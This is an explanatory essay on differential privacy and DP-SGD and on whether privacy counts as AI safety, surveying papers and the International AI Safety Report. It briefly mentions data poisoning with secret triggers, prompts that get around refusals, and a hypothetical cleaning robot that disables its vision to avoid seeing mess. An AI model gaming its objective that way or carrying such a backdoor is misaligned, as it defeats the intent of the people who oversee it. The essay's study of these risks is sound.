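# Differential privacy and AI model safety: whether one is part of the other, and how it relates to alignment, robustness and governance

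## What differential privacy guarantees and how a model is trained with it

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee about randomized procedures that use data. A procedure has it when adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome only slightly. In machine learning, the procedure is the training run, the records are texts, images or patient files, and the outcome is the trained model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes differential privacy as a technology that quantifies the risk to people whose information appears in a dataset.

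Whether differential privacy is part of AI model safety depends on whether protecting personal data is part of making a model safe and, if so, whether differential privacy is a good way to do that. People answer the first question differently depending on how broadly they define "safety". The answer to the second depends on what differential privacy guarantees, how strong the guarantee is at the settings developers actually use, and what they give up to get it. These are hard to judge without knowing the definition of differential privacy.

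### How a model can give away its training data

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it fits a large set of examples. Developers want those parameters to encode general patterns. An introduction for practitioners, *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?*, contrasts a pattern worth learning (smokers have more heart disease) with a fact about one person (Jane Smith has heart disease). Ordinary training has no step that keeps the general pattern and discards the personal fact. Good performance on new data doesn't prove that a model protects privacy, because performance is averaged over many cases and the person at risk may be an outlier.

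Memorisation is a model's capacity to reproduce particular training text. In an extraction attack, someone gets the model to output memorised text. In a membership inference attack, the attacker only tries to learn whether a given record was in the training data, but if the data came from a cancer clinic, that alone discloses a diagnosis.

Deleting names from a dataset does not reliably prevent people from being identified. Netflix once gave entrants in a competition a set of film ratings without customers' names, and researchers identified some of the customers by matching the ratings with ones those customers had posted on the Internet Movie Database. How well deleting names protects people depends on what an attacker already knows, which nobody can list in advance, whereas differential privacy makes no assumption about the attacker's knowledge.

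### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. Let M be a randomised procedure, D and D′ any two neighbouring datasets, and S any set of possible outcomes. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The left side is the probability that the outcome falls in S when the procedure runs on D. The right side is the same probability for the neighbour D′, multiplied by e^ε (e is about 2.718), plus δ. Because D and D′ can swap places, the inequality limits the difference in both directions. Epsilon (ε) bounds how far the probabilities can shift, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding that bound. If both were 0, the procedure would be perfectly private but useless, because its outcome would not depend on the data at all.

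The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of outputs S, so it covers even the most unusual record anyone could add. It describes the training procedure, so nobody can determine ε by inspecting the finished model.

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the version of differential privacy without δ in 2006 for statistical databases (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, 2025). *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi et al., 2006) added δ the same year. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan et al., 2016) made the idea workable for deep neural networks.

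*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, by the privacy blogger Ted, illustrates the definition with an old survey technique. People are asked whether they have used illegal drugs. Each respondent secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads or no for tails. A drug user then says yes with probability 75%, and a non-user with probability 25%. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), and δ is zero. A single yes is weak evidence that the respondent has used drugs, but the total can still be used to estimate how many people have. Out of 1,000 answers, about 500 are random, and about 250 of those are yes. If 400 people say yes, then about 150 of the 500 truthful answers are yes, which suggests that about 30% of respondents have used drugs.

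*How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) describes a worst case that shows how small δ should be. Suppose each record has a telltale output that occurs with probability δ and could never occur without that record. With n records, an attacker can expect to expose δ × n of them. For a million records, that is ten records at δ = 10⁻⁵ and 0.01 at δ = 10⁻⁸. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ far below 1/n. With the Gaussian noise that developers add in practice, a somewhat looser bound still holds when the ε bound fails, so the failure is not all-or-nothing as it is in the worst case.

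### What a given ε means for an attacker

If ε = 2 and we ignore δ, no outcome can be more than about 7.4 (e²) times as likely with a record as without it. Suppose an attacker knows the entire training set except for one person's record and wants to know whether that record was used. The attacker's suspicion before seeing the model can be expressed as betting odds. According to Ted, the odds after seeing the model are at most e^ε times the odds before.

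An attacker who starts 1% sure has odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying these by 7.4 gives 7.4 to 99, so the attacker can become at most 6.9% sure. An attacker who starts 50% sure has even odds, which can rise to at most 7.4 to 1, or 88%. The odds can also fall by at most a factor of 7.4, so the second attacker cannot become less than 12% sure. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* proves that a similar limit on changes in belief holds when δ is above zero.

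The same arithmetic for other values shows how fast the protection thins out:

| ε | Largest likelihood ratio (e^ε) | Attacker starts 1% sure, ends at most | Attacker starts 50% sure, ends at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

Stating the bound in terms of error rates brings it closer to how researchers score membership inference. The inequalities that Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal set out imply that, at ε = 2, an attacker who wrongly flags only 1% of the records that were not in the data can correctly flag at most 7.4% of those that were.

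In their 2023 guide, Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 1 a strong guarantee and ε ≤ 10 a reasonable one for machine learning, and say that anything above 10 offers little or no formal protection. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps roughly the same thresholds. Judging by the bottom row of the table, "reasonable" seems generous, and the 2023 guide concedes that guarantees near ε = 10 might seem dubious. It argues that the bound is pessimistic for two reasons. The bound assumes an attacker who knows every other record, and the usual way of calculating ε also assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate stage of training, when usually only the final model is released. This is a fair point, but it relies on assumptions about likely attackers rather than on a theorem. A small ε is good evidence on its own, but a large one needs other support, such as evidence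 that the developer's own attacks on the model failed.

### What counts as one record

Differential privacy is defined in terms of adding or removing one record, and the privacy unit is whatever counts as one record. The unit matters as much as ε, but headlines tend to leave it out.

Example-level privacy protects a single training example, which is enough if each person contributed only one. The guarantee for several examples together, known as group privacy, is weaker. Ponomareva and colleagues, in the later guide, give the case of a bank's chat assistant. A customer may mention the same account number in many conversations, and a model that barely depends on any one conversation can still learn the number from all of them. User-level privacy avoids this by treating everything from one customer as a single record.

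A language model's training corpus does not divide naturally into people, so developers usually divide it into sequences of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. *VaultGemma* (2025), the report on a Google language model trained with differential privacy from the start, states ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for sequences of 1,024 tokens. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses a whole document as the unit in its experiments with Wikipedia, to imitate settings in which each document belongs to a different person. An ε of 2 means something different in each case. The "strong" and "reasonable" labels also do not automatically apply to token sequences, because the 2023 guide attaches them to user-level privacy, or to data in which each user contributes at most one example.

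Choosing a larger unit isn't always practical, partly because it leaves fewer units. Ponomareva and colleagues put the minimum for privately adjusting a large language model at tens of thousands of units. A company can easily have that many users, but a group of hospitals that wants to protect each hospital as a whole will never have that many members. Protecting each real person would require labels showing everyone whom each piece of text concerns, which developers almost never have. An email, for example, has a sender and a recipient, and may well be about somebody else.

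Some researchers define neighbouring datasets by replacing one record with another instead of adding or removing one. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the same ε is about twice as strong a guarantee under this definition, and ε values from the two definitions are not directly comparable.

### Composition and post-processing

When analyses reuse the same data, their privacy losses add up, a rule called composition. If a hospital publishes two independent analyses of its records, each with ε = 2, together they have ε = 4. Each result can be at most 7.4 times as likely with a given patient as without, and because the analyses use separate randomness, these ratios multiply to at most about 55. The δs add as well. If the analyses use separate halves of the records, with no patient in both, the losses don't add, and the weaker guarantee applies to the whole. Practitioners call ε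 a privacy budget because each repeated use of the data uses up some of the protection.

Under the post-processing rule, nothing anyone does to the output weakens the guarantee, as long as they do not go back to the original data. The guarantee holds even if an attacker queries the model a million times, studies its parameters or combines it with other databases. The rule also allows a developer to train a text generator with differential privacy and sample artificial documents from it. Staff can then read, label and filter those documents, or train an ordinary model on them, without further privacy loss. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend this approach partly because the developer can lock away or erase the generator, leaving outsiders only the documents to attack.

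Both rules apply only to what has gone through the private procedure. Ponomareva and colleagues warn in the 2023 guide that developers overlook side channels, which can include a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) built from the sensitive text without protection. A developer who trains twenty versions on private data and releases the best has also used the data twenty times, and has to account for every use.

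### One step of DP-SGD

Abadi and colleagues' method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), controls each record's influence during training. They explain that training a neural network normally and adding noise to the final parameters fails because nobody has a tight bound on how much one record can change those parameters, and enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

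Ordinary stochastic gradient descent repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which changing the parameters would most increase the error) and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. DP-SGD changes this process in two places. An invented example with two parameters, currently 1.000 and 2.000, shows both changes.

The algorithm first samples a batch, including each record in the dataset independently with the same small probability. Suppose it draws four records, which is also the expected number. It then computes a separate gradient for each record, whereas ordinary training needs only the average. Finally, it clips the gradients by scaling down any that are longer than a chosen maximum, here 1, to that length without changing their direction.

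| Record | Gradient | Length | Gradient after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (0.0, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.0, 0.5) |
| 4 | (6.0, 8.0) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The clipped gradients sum to (0.3, 2.5). The algorithm adds random noise to each number, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Its standard deviation is the clipping length times a noise multiplier, which in this example is also 1. If the draws are 0.5 and −0.7, the noisy sum is (0.8, 1.8). Dividing by the batch size of four gives (0.20, 0.45). With a learning rate of 0.1, the algorithm subtracts a tenth of that from the parameters, which become 0.980 and 1.955.

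Record 4 is unusual, perhaps a patient with a rare condition. Without it, the clipped sum would have been (−0.3, 1.7) instead of (0.3, 2.5). These two points are exactly 1 apart, which is no more than the typical size of the noise on each number, so someone who sees the noisy sum cannot tell with any confidence whether record 4 was included. Without clipping, removing the record would have moved the sum by 10, and noise of size 1 would not have hidden the change. Many developers also clip gradients in ordinary training to keep it stable, but they clip the batch average, which does not limit any single record's contribution to that average.

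Each training step loses some privacy, and a run has thousands of steps, so simply adding the losses would soon give an ε that is far too large. Random sampling reduces the total, because a record with only a small chance of being in the batch loses correspondingly less privacy at that step. Abadi and colleagues also devised a tighter way to add the losses, called the moments accountant. The privacy loss for any outcome is the logarithm of how many times likelier that outcome is with the record than without it. This loss varies with the noise. The accountant tracks its whole distribution through quantities called moments, whose logarithms add from step to step, and converts the result to ε and δ only at the end.

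For a training run of 10,000 steps, each sampling 1% of the data, with a noise multiplier of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier theorem gave ε ≈ 9.34, while the moments accountant gives 1.26. These values correspond to likelihood ratios of about 11,000 and 3.5. A reported ε is thus a proven upper limit, and the true privacy loss may be lower.

The privacy proof also has to match how the model was trained. The proof assumes that each step uses a random sample of the data, but much training software shuffles the data once and works through it in order because that is faster. The 2023 guide by Ponomareva and colleagues describes it as common, though inaccurate, to train with shuffled data and report the better privacy figures calculated for random sampling.

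DP-SGD remains the standard method for private training. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) calls it the state of the art and lists Google and Meta among its users. Its drawbacks come from the steps above. Computing a separate gradient for each record takes more time and memory than computing one average. Clipping reduces the influence of unusual records, and noise obscures what the model could learn from the rest. The main remedy is a larger batch, which dilutes the noise because the algorithm adds it only once per batch. In the example, the noise in the averaged gradient had a standard deviation of 0.25, about as large as the signal. *VaultGemma*'s training used about 518,000 sequences per batch for 100,000 steps, with a noise multiplier of 0.61, so the noise in its averaged gradient had a standard deviation of roughly a millionth of the clipping length.

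*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* cites scaling results in which the best model size for 10²² arithmetic operations is about 100 million parameters with private training and about 10 billion without it. Private training can also reduce accuracy severely when data are scarce. The 2023 guide by Ponomareva and colleagues reports that the best private model on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8 without extra data, while the same network trained normally reached 76.8%.

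### The rest of the safety field

Differential privacy is one of several related lines of work. Another deals with data poisoning, an attack that also concerns the training stage. The attacker plants records in the training data to change how the model behaves, for instance so that it responds to a secret trigger phrase. Extraction attacks, by contrast, try to get information out of the model.

Adversarial robustness is a finished model's ability to behave correctly when someone gives it inputs designed to make it fail, such as a road sign with a few stickers added so that a camera system misreads it, or a prompt worded to get around a chatbot's refusals.

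Alignment means making a model do what its developers and users intend. Much of the practical work is preference training, in which people or other AI systems judge which of two answers is better and the developer adjusts the model accordingly. Those judgements and the conversations they refer to are data about people.

Governance covers the laws, standards and company rules that determine who may build or release a model, what they must test or disclose beforehand, and who is responsible for any harm.

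## Arguments from definition: which meanings of "AI safety" include privacy

Suppose a language model's training text includes a web page with a private person's phone number. A user asks the model for a plumber, and the model outputs that number. Later, someone trying to extract training data enters thousands of prompts until the model outputs the same number. The phone's owner may suffer the same intrusion in both cases. Researchers define "AI safety" in several ways, and whether each case counts as a safety failure depends on the definition.

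The label affects which research is eligible for funding. The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme expressly excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries. A project on the deliberate leak would not have qualified, though one on the plumber leak might have.

### Safety as the prevention of harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define the field broadly: a research project belongs to AI safety exactly when it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. The definition covers harms of any size, intended or not, including both phone-number leaks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini name privacy, algorithmic bias and misinformation among the topics it includes, and object that the field tends to treat all of these as marginal.

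Many researchers would say they accept this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field often works with narrower ones. One is the catastrophic conception, on which AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. As evidence they cite a 2024 study of the field's culture, which found that practitioners are generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events. They also cite the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers whose stated main reason for existing is the danger from powerful misaligned AI. On this conception, neither phone-number leak is a safety failure.

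The engineering conception makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in a system, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce the total risk. Work counts as AI safety only if it uses that discipline's methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that this excludes philosophical work on whether capable AI agents would seek power, as well as proposals to license large training runs. The conception would probably include differentially private training methods such as DP-SGD, since differential privacy quantifies a specific risk and provably limits it.

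Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering to choose between the three. They ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, whatever people currently mean by the term. They say a good concept should explain what unites the research that everyone accepts as AI safety, and that using it should help reduce harm from AI.

On unity, they argue that much of the accepted core of the field consists of experiments on existing models. Work on adversarial robustness, interpretability (explaining how a model computes its outputs) and preference training has no special connection to catastrophe, so the catastrophic conception would arbitrarily exclude much of it. Mild and severe harms also share causes. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material. Similarly, memorisation can lead a model to recite either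 a stranger's phone number or a hazardous laboratory protocol.

On harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imagined research communities. The first chooses which projects to fund and which experts to consult only by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only engineering methods. Either restriction excludes some projects that would have prevented harm, so the first community prevents the most. They also give more practical reasons against narrow definitions. Under the catastrophic conception, a paper about today's models counts as safety research only if it also claims that its results will carry over to future ones, and in practice only people who already hold that view will add the claim. A narrow definition would also let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

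The argument about unity shows that a definition limited to catastrophe does not cover the field. But it starts from research that everyone already accepts as AI safety, which does not include privacy. An intermediate definition, such as "preventing harm from what a model does when people use it", might unify the accepted research just as well while leaving out much of data protection. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that no narrower definition could do better, but they examine only two.

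The argument about harm assumes much of its conclusion. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the unrestricted community ranks projects by the harm they prevent, but a real community that adopted the wide definition might have no good way to rank phone-number leaks against cyberattacks. The comparison supports judging projects by the harm they prevent, which a community could do under almost any label.

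Even the wide definition may not cover everything that people value in privacy. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that safety work assumes that an outcome is harmful and that someone could measure whether it occurred. They place questions about who may legitimately hold power, and about justice for people whom AI has already harmed, outside the field. Suppose a researcher works out that a certain patient's record was in a training set, tells nobody and forgets about it. It is debatable whether this harmed the patient. Someone who regards privacy as a right may still want to prevent it, and to that extent their reason for the work is not safety.

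Safety engineers outside AI have usually worked with a shorter list of harms. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from a common industrial definition of safety: freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, where health includes severe psychological injury. Under this definition, a leaked phone number would be a safety matter only if it led to something worse, for example if a stalker used it to find and attack its owner. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) takes a middle position. It would add psychological harm but leave out systemic harm, on the grounds that current safety methods cannot handle it. On that view, the leak could become a safety matter if it led to a campaign of threatening calls, but the leak alone probably would not be one.

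### Accidents and attacks

Other definitions divide failures by cause. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an influential early agenda, concentrated on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its running example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route, or switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess to clean.

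"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the research agenda by Amodei and colleagues, includes privacy in a list near its end headed "Related Problems in Safety", along with fairness and security. Both works it cites for privacy are about differential privacy: a survey, and the DP-SGD paper by Abadi and colleagues, which was then in press. The agenda therefore treats differential privacy as a neighbouring topic. Amodei and colleagues say they strongly support work on privacy, and that the listed topics are closely related to accidents or overlap with them.

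Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite this agenda as a sign that researchers already accept something like the harm-based definition. That reading is generous, because the agenda's definition covers only accidents and its introduction names privacy as a different concern. The plumber leak still fits the agenda's definition, because it was unintended, harmed someone, and resulted from how the developer trained the model.

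*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety, which protects the outside world from the system, from security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. It puts the confidentiality of training data under security and lists membership inference and extraction as threats to it, which makes the deliberate phone-number leak a security failure. But it also describes how an attacker can break a security property and thereby harm people, and it places that harm under safety. The phone's owner is part of the outside world, so the same attack can be a failure of both safety and security.

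In an appendix, however, Qi and colleagues treat privacy as a separate discipline, alongside fairness and copyright, with differential privacy among its standard techniques. They say that accidental disclosure of user data by a chatbot and deliberate extraction both directly expose safety or security risks. They regard membership inference as mainly a traditional privacy concern that can lead to safety or security problems indirectly.

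*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) draws the sharpest division, based on intent. It defines safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks. Its example is a message from Alice to Bob. To detect errors caused by noise on the line, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes on arrival. But a forger could alter the message and compute a new checksum, so to detect forgery Alice needs a message authentication code, which requires a secret key.

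Lin and colleagues classify membership inference as a security problem, along with model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training inputs from the model. When they sort the concerns of particular industries, they list the privacy of patient data and the confidentiality of chatbot data under security, and concerns such as diagnostic accuracy and the prevention of false or toxic answers under safety. By this classification, differential privacy would be a security tool.

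Putting data confidentiality under security, as though every leak needed an adversary, does not quite follow from their own definition. They define safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, among others, despite uncertainty about such things as the training data. If a model recites a stranger's phone number to someone looking for a plumber, it causes an unintended harmful outcome without any attacker, which is a safety failure by that definition.

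Their example of the message also suggests why the division matters less for differential privacy than for many other tools. Alice's authentication code detects both forgeries and random noise. Differential privacy is similar, because its inequality limits a record's effect on what the model does whether the user is curious, careless or hostile.

According to Qi and colleagues, safety researchers often estimate the average risk under typical conditions, while security researchers plan for the worst case. A fault that occurs by accident once in a million times may occur every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it. Differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee, so in form it belongs with security, even though it also covers accidents. Many other defences work only on average. For example, training a model to decline requests for private phone numbers might stop nearly all accidental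 leaks but very few determined attackers. Distinguishing accidents from attacks therefore helps developers choose tests and defences, even if it is a poor way to decide whether privacy is part of safety.

### The phone number under each definition

Some of the verdicts below are inferences, because most of these definitions were not written with this case in mind.

| Definition | The model recites the number to an ordinary user | The model recites it to someone trying to extract it |
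|---|---|---|
| Prevention of any harm from AI (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) | Safety | Safety |
| Catastrophic harm from future systems | Not safety | Not safety |
| Branch of safety engineering | Safety, if engineers can treat it as a hazard | The same |
| Harm to health, property or the environment (the baseline in Fearnley and Habli) | Not safety, unless injury or loss follows | The same |
| Accidents (Amodei and colleagues) | Fits the definition of an accident, though they list privacy as a related problem | Related problem |
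| Protecting the world or protecting the system (Qi and colleagues) | A privacy breach that exposes a safety or security risk | Security, with the harm to the owner under safety |
| Unintended harm or deliberate attack (Lin and colleagues) | Safety by their definition, security by their sorting | Security |

The user's intention changes the verdict only in the last three rows. For those definitions, the question of whether "privacy" as a whole is part of safety is too broad, because one memorised number can cause both kinds of failure.

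A leak still matters if it is classified as a security problem rather than a safety problem. Lin and colleagues and Qi and colleagues argue that security is often a precondition for safety and that developers have to manage both. Someone who cites them to show that differential privacy is not a safety technique may be right about the label, but their arguments do not support leaving it out of a plan to manage a model's risks. Broader definitions of safety are also common. The International AI Safety Report, for example, counts malicious use as a safety matter.

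The US and the UK have also moved to frame AI safety primarily as a security issue, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), which warns that a narrow approach might leave out ethical concerns such as bias. Whether such a policy covers privacy depends on what a government means by "security". The confidentiality of training data is a central concern if the term means protecting AI systems from attack, but the privacy of one person's phone number probably isn't covered if it means protecting the nation from weapons and hostile states.

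### Whether a wide definition dilutes attention

Critics of the wide definition worry that it draws attention away from the most severe risks. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky wants one name for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making sure banks' AI systems lend fairly, because different problems need different thinking. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, asks only that people name the specific problem they mean.

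Albergotti compares AI safety to workplace safety. The US workplace safety agency protects workers from physical harm, and it would do that job worse if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. Including disputed matters such as content moderation in "safety" may also turn people who dislike those policies against the whole field, including its work on biological weapons. Albergotti's example of sprawl is the mandate of the US AI Safety Institute, which ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy to workforce skills.

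Fearnley and Habli give an academic version of the objection, though they take no overall side. They describe the widening of "safety" as concept creep, a psychologist's term for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. They warn that if everything becomes a safety issue, the word may stop guiding anyone's work. They also cite a concern that blurring safety with other good properties lets companies present ordinary gains in capability as gains in safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a similar complaint about the narrow definition, which they think would help companies mislead the public.

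One reply is historical. Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that foundational work on safe algorithms always used a broad definition and that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. Albergotti instead writes that for most of the preceding decade, a small group used "AI safety" for catastrophic risks, and people who worked on bias or surveillance saw themselves as working in other fields. The 2016 agenda fits neither account well. Amodei and colleagues set privacy aside, but they also thought it unnecessary to invoke superintelligent machines and preferred to study practical failures of ordinary machine learning.

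Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work should be prioritized on its merits. Under their definition, research on catastrophic risk loses only its automatic priority. It still comes first if it prevents more harm than other work, and putting it first otherwise would make a community less safe. They suspect that it does not prevent more harm, but their reply does not depend on that.

This answers the charge that a wide definition makes a leaked phone number as serious as a pandemic. It doesn't fully answer Albergotti, who worries about how agencies and politicians behave when a single term covers too much. Officials may never compare the merits of such different projects, or may compare them badly. Both sides argue from what seems likely, and neither offers data on whether a wider label has moved money or staff away from catastrophic risks.

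Defining "safety" precisely may be a better remedy than defining it narrowly. Fearnley and Habli see one benefit of the wider concept in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A developer who can no longer assume that everyone means physical harm has to say which harms the argument covers and for whom. That would meet much of Aguirre's request. Differential privacy suits safety cases because its guarantee is meaningful only if the developer states ε, δ and the privacy unit.

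The objection is also weaker for privacy than for some other topics. Privacy already has its own specialists and laws, so calling it a safety matter need not take alignment researchers away from their work. For the same reason, the label may do little for privacy. Privacy does compete with other safety work when private training uses computing power that work needs, or makes the model worse at something that matters. Both problems depend on the method a developer picks, not on how safety is defined.

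### Privacy as a goal and differential privacy as a method

Someone can accept that preventing leaks of personal data is a safety goal and still doubt that differential privacy is a safety method. A good method has to make leaks less likely without causing greater harm elsewhere, and compare well with simpler measures such as deleting phone numbers from the training text.

The harm-based definition classifies research by its aim, so a project on differential privacy that aims to reduce harm counts as AI safety research even if the technique turns out to be useless. The definition does not settle whether private training makes a particular model safer, which takes mathematics and measurement to answer.

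The phone number shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that a model whose training data did not include the number would produce it by luck once in ten billion tries, as if guessing ten random digits. *VaultGemma*'s guarantee has ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each training sequence. If the number appears in just one training sequence, the chance that the model recites it on a given try is at most 7.4 times the chance of a lucky guess, plus δ, which is less than one in a billion. Over ten thousand tries, the chance of seeing the number at least once is below one in a hundred thousand.

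If the number appears in ten sequences, perhaps because its owner posted it in ten advertisements, only group privacy protects it, and applying the inequality ten times gives a limit of about 6% per try. With twelve sequences, the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee. A leak is classified the same way under every definition in the table whether the number appeared once or twelve times, so the goal is the same in both cases, although the method's guarantee covers only the first.

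Differentially private training does nothing about privacy failures that don't involve training data, such as a software fault that shows one user's conversation to another. It can also cause harm. If a hospital trains a diagnostic model with so much noise that it misses more tumours, the patients whose records the noise protects may be worse off overall. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition is the most welcoming to privacy, but it judges work by the harm it prevents, so those missed tumours would count against differential privacy.

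Differential privacy can be useful for safety even if privacy is not itself a safety goal. It limits how much each training record can influence the model, including any record an attacker has planted. A researcher who cares only about sabotage could therefore want it, provided the limit is tight enough to matter given the number of records an attacker can plant.

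## Documents: where safety reports, standards, laws and company frameworks place privacy

Governments, standards bodies and companies must decide what "AI safety" means when they write reports or rules about it. Their documents show how they use the term and which risks they prioritize, but not whether that usage is right. A committee may leave privacy out because it considers privacy a different subject, or only because a data protection regulator already deals with it. The reasons an institution gives therefore matter more than the heading it puts privacy under.

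### Two editions of the International AI Safety Report

The sharpest contrast is between two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review of general-purpose AI (AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks). Governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England backed the review, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition, Bengio (2025), is the work of 96 experts, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

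That edition treats privacy as a safety matter. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts privacy among the systemic risks, along with job losses, environmental damage and copyright infringement. It defines privacy as the right of people and groups to decide who may see or use sensitive information about them and what they do, which is much broader than protection from leaks.

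Bengio and the other experts divide privacy risks into three groups. Training risks come from collecting personal data and from models that memorise it. Use risks arise when a system handles sensitive information, for example when a medical AI assistant looks up a patient's records before answering a doctor. The third group is risks from people who use AI to invade someone's privacy, such as a stalker who uses a model to work out where a photograph was taken.

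Differential privacy applies only to part of the first group. It limits what a model reveals about a training record, but it doesn't give people a say in whether a developer collects their data. The experts point out that many systems learn from public web pages containing personal details about people who never agreed to that use. Even if a developer trained on those pages with a very small ε, those people still would not have consented.

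The short passage on differential privacy describes the method as limiting how much a model can learn about any individual's data, which is true only if the privacy unit is all of a person's data. It then lists the drawbacks of privacy-preserving training in general, which can considerably reduce accuracy, is difficult to apply to large models, and may not suit general-purpose models trained on text.

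The experts see more promise in a two-stage approach, in which a developer trains a model on public data and then adapts it to medical or financial records with strong privacy guarantees. At the time, developers had rarely done this. They also warn against relying on artificial training data as a substitute. Very useful artificial records may carry as much information as the originals and allow mostly the same attacks, so strong differential privacy is still necessary.

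A chart in the 2025 edition ranks privacy measures by feasibility. Of the three measures for training risks, private training comes last, after careful data collection and documentation and the removal of personal details from the training text. The experts call removal cost-effective, although it misses some details. The ranking is a judgement about what developers could readily do in January 2025, and Google's *VaultGemma* appeared later that year. It does not compare how well the measures protect people once adopted.

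The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, has no section on privacy risks or technical methods for privacy. According to a footnote, its scope is narrower than the 2025 edition's, "which also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". It covers only "emerging risks", which it defines as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

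In the foreword, Bengio says the change followed extensive consultation and gives two reasons for it. The first is that uncertainty about frontier risks is high, which makes a rigorous review especially valuable there. The second is that a narrower report complements other efforts, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which considers broader concerns. These reasons describe a division of labour and don't imply that privacy is unimportant or that the first edition was wrong to include it.

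The new edition still gives some support to the view that privacy lies outside safety. Bengio and colleagues cite the declaration governments issued at Bletchley Park, which says that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier of AI and mentions misuse, control and cybersecurity. They then describe privacy, along with human rights, fairness and accountability, as one of the "broader AI impacts" that the declaration also recognised. This wording contrasts privacy with safety risks but does not rule out privacy being one.

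The 2026 edition also covers more than catastrophic risks. It kept a chapter on the labour market, added one on human autonomy, and covers scams and non-consensual intimate images, which harm one person at a time. A topic's connection to advancing capabilities determines whether it stays in the report, and that test would split privacy in two. Models have memorised training text for years, so a recited phone number is hardly an emerging risk. But the first edition noted that general-purpose AI can infer personal facts more cheaply, quickly and widely than people can, and that ability is likely to grow as models improve. Inference therefore has the better claim to be an emerging risk, but differential privacy does not address it.

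Between the two editions, a November update on safeguards, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), stated that technical safeguards typically serve two related goals: preventing misuse, and preventing malfunctions or limiting their damage. A model that recites a stranger's phone number could count as malfunctioning, but the update's example of a malfunction is a factually incorrect output, and a leaked number is harmful because it is correct. The update does treat training data as a safety concern in other ways, when it discusses removing hazardous knowledge from training text and the danger that attackers will plant malicious documents there.

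### American and European documents

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, summarise the framework's four functions as govern, map, measure and manage, and note that it emphasises defining risks in the context where an organisation uses the system.

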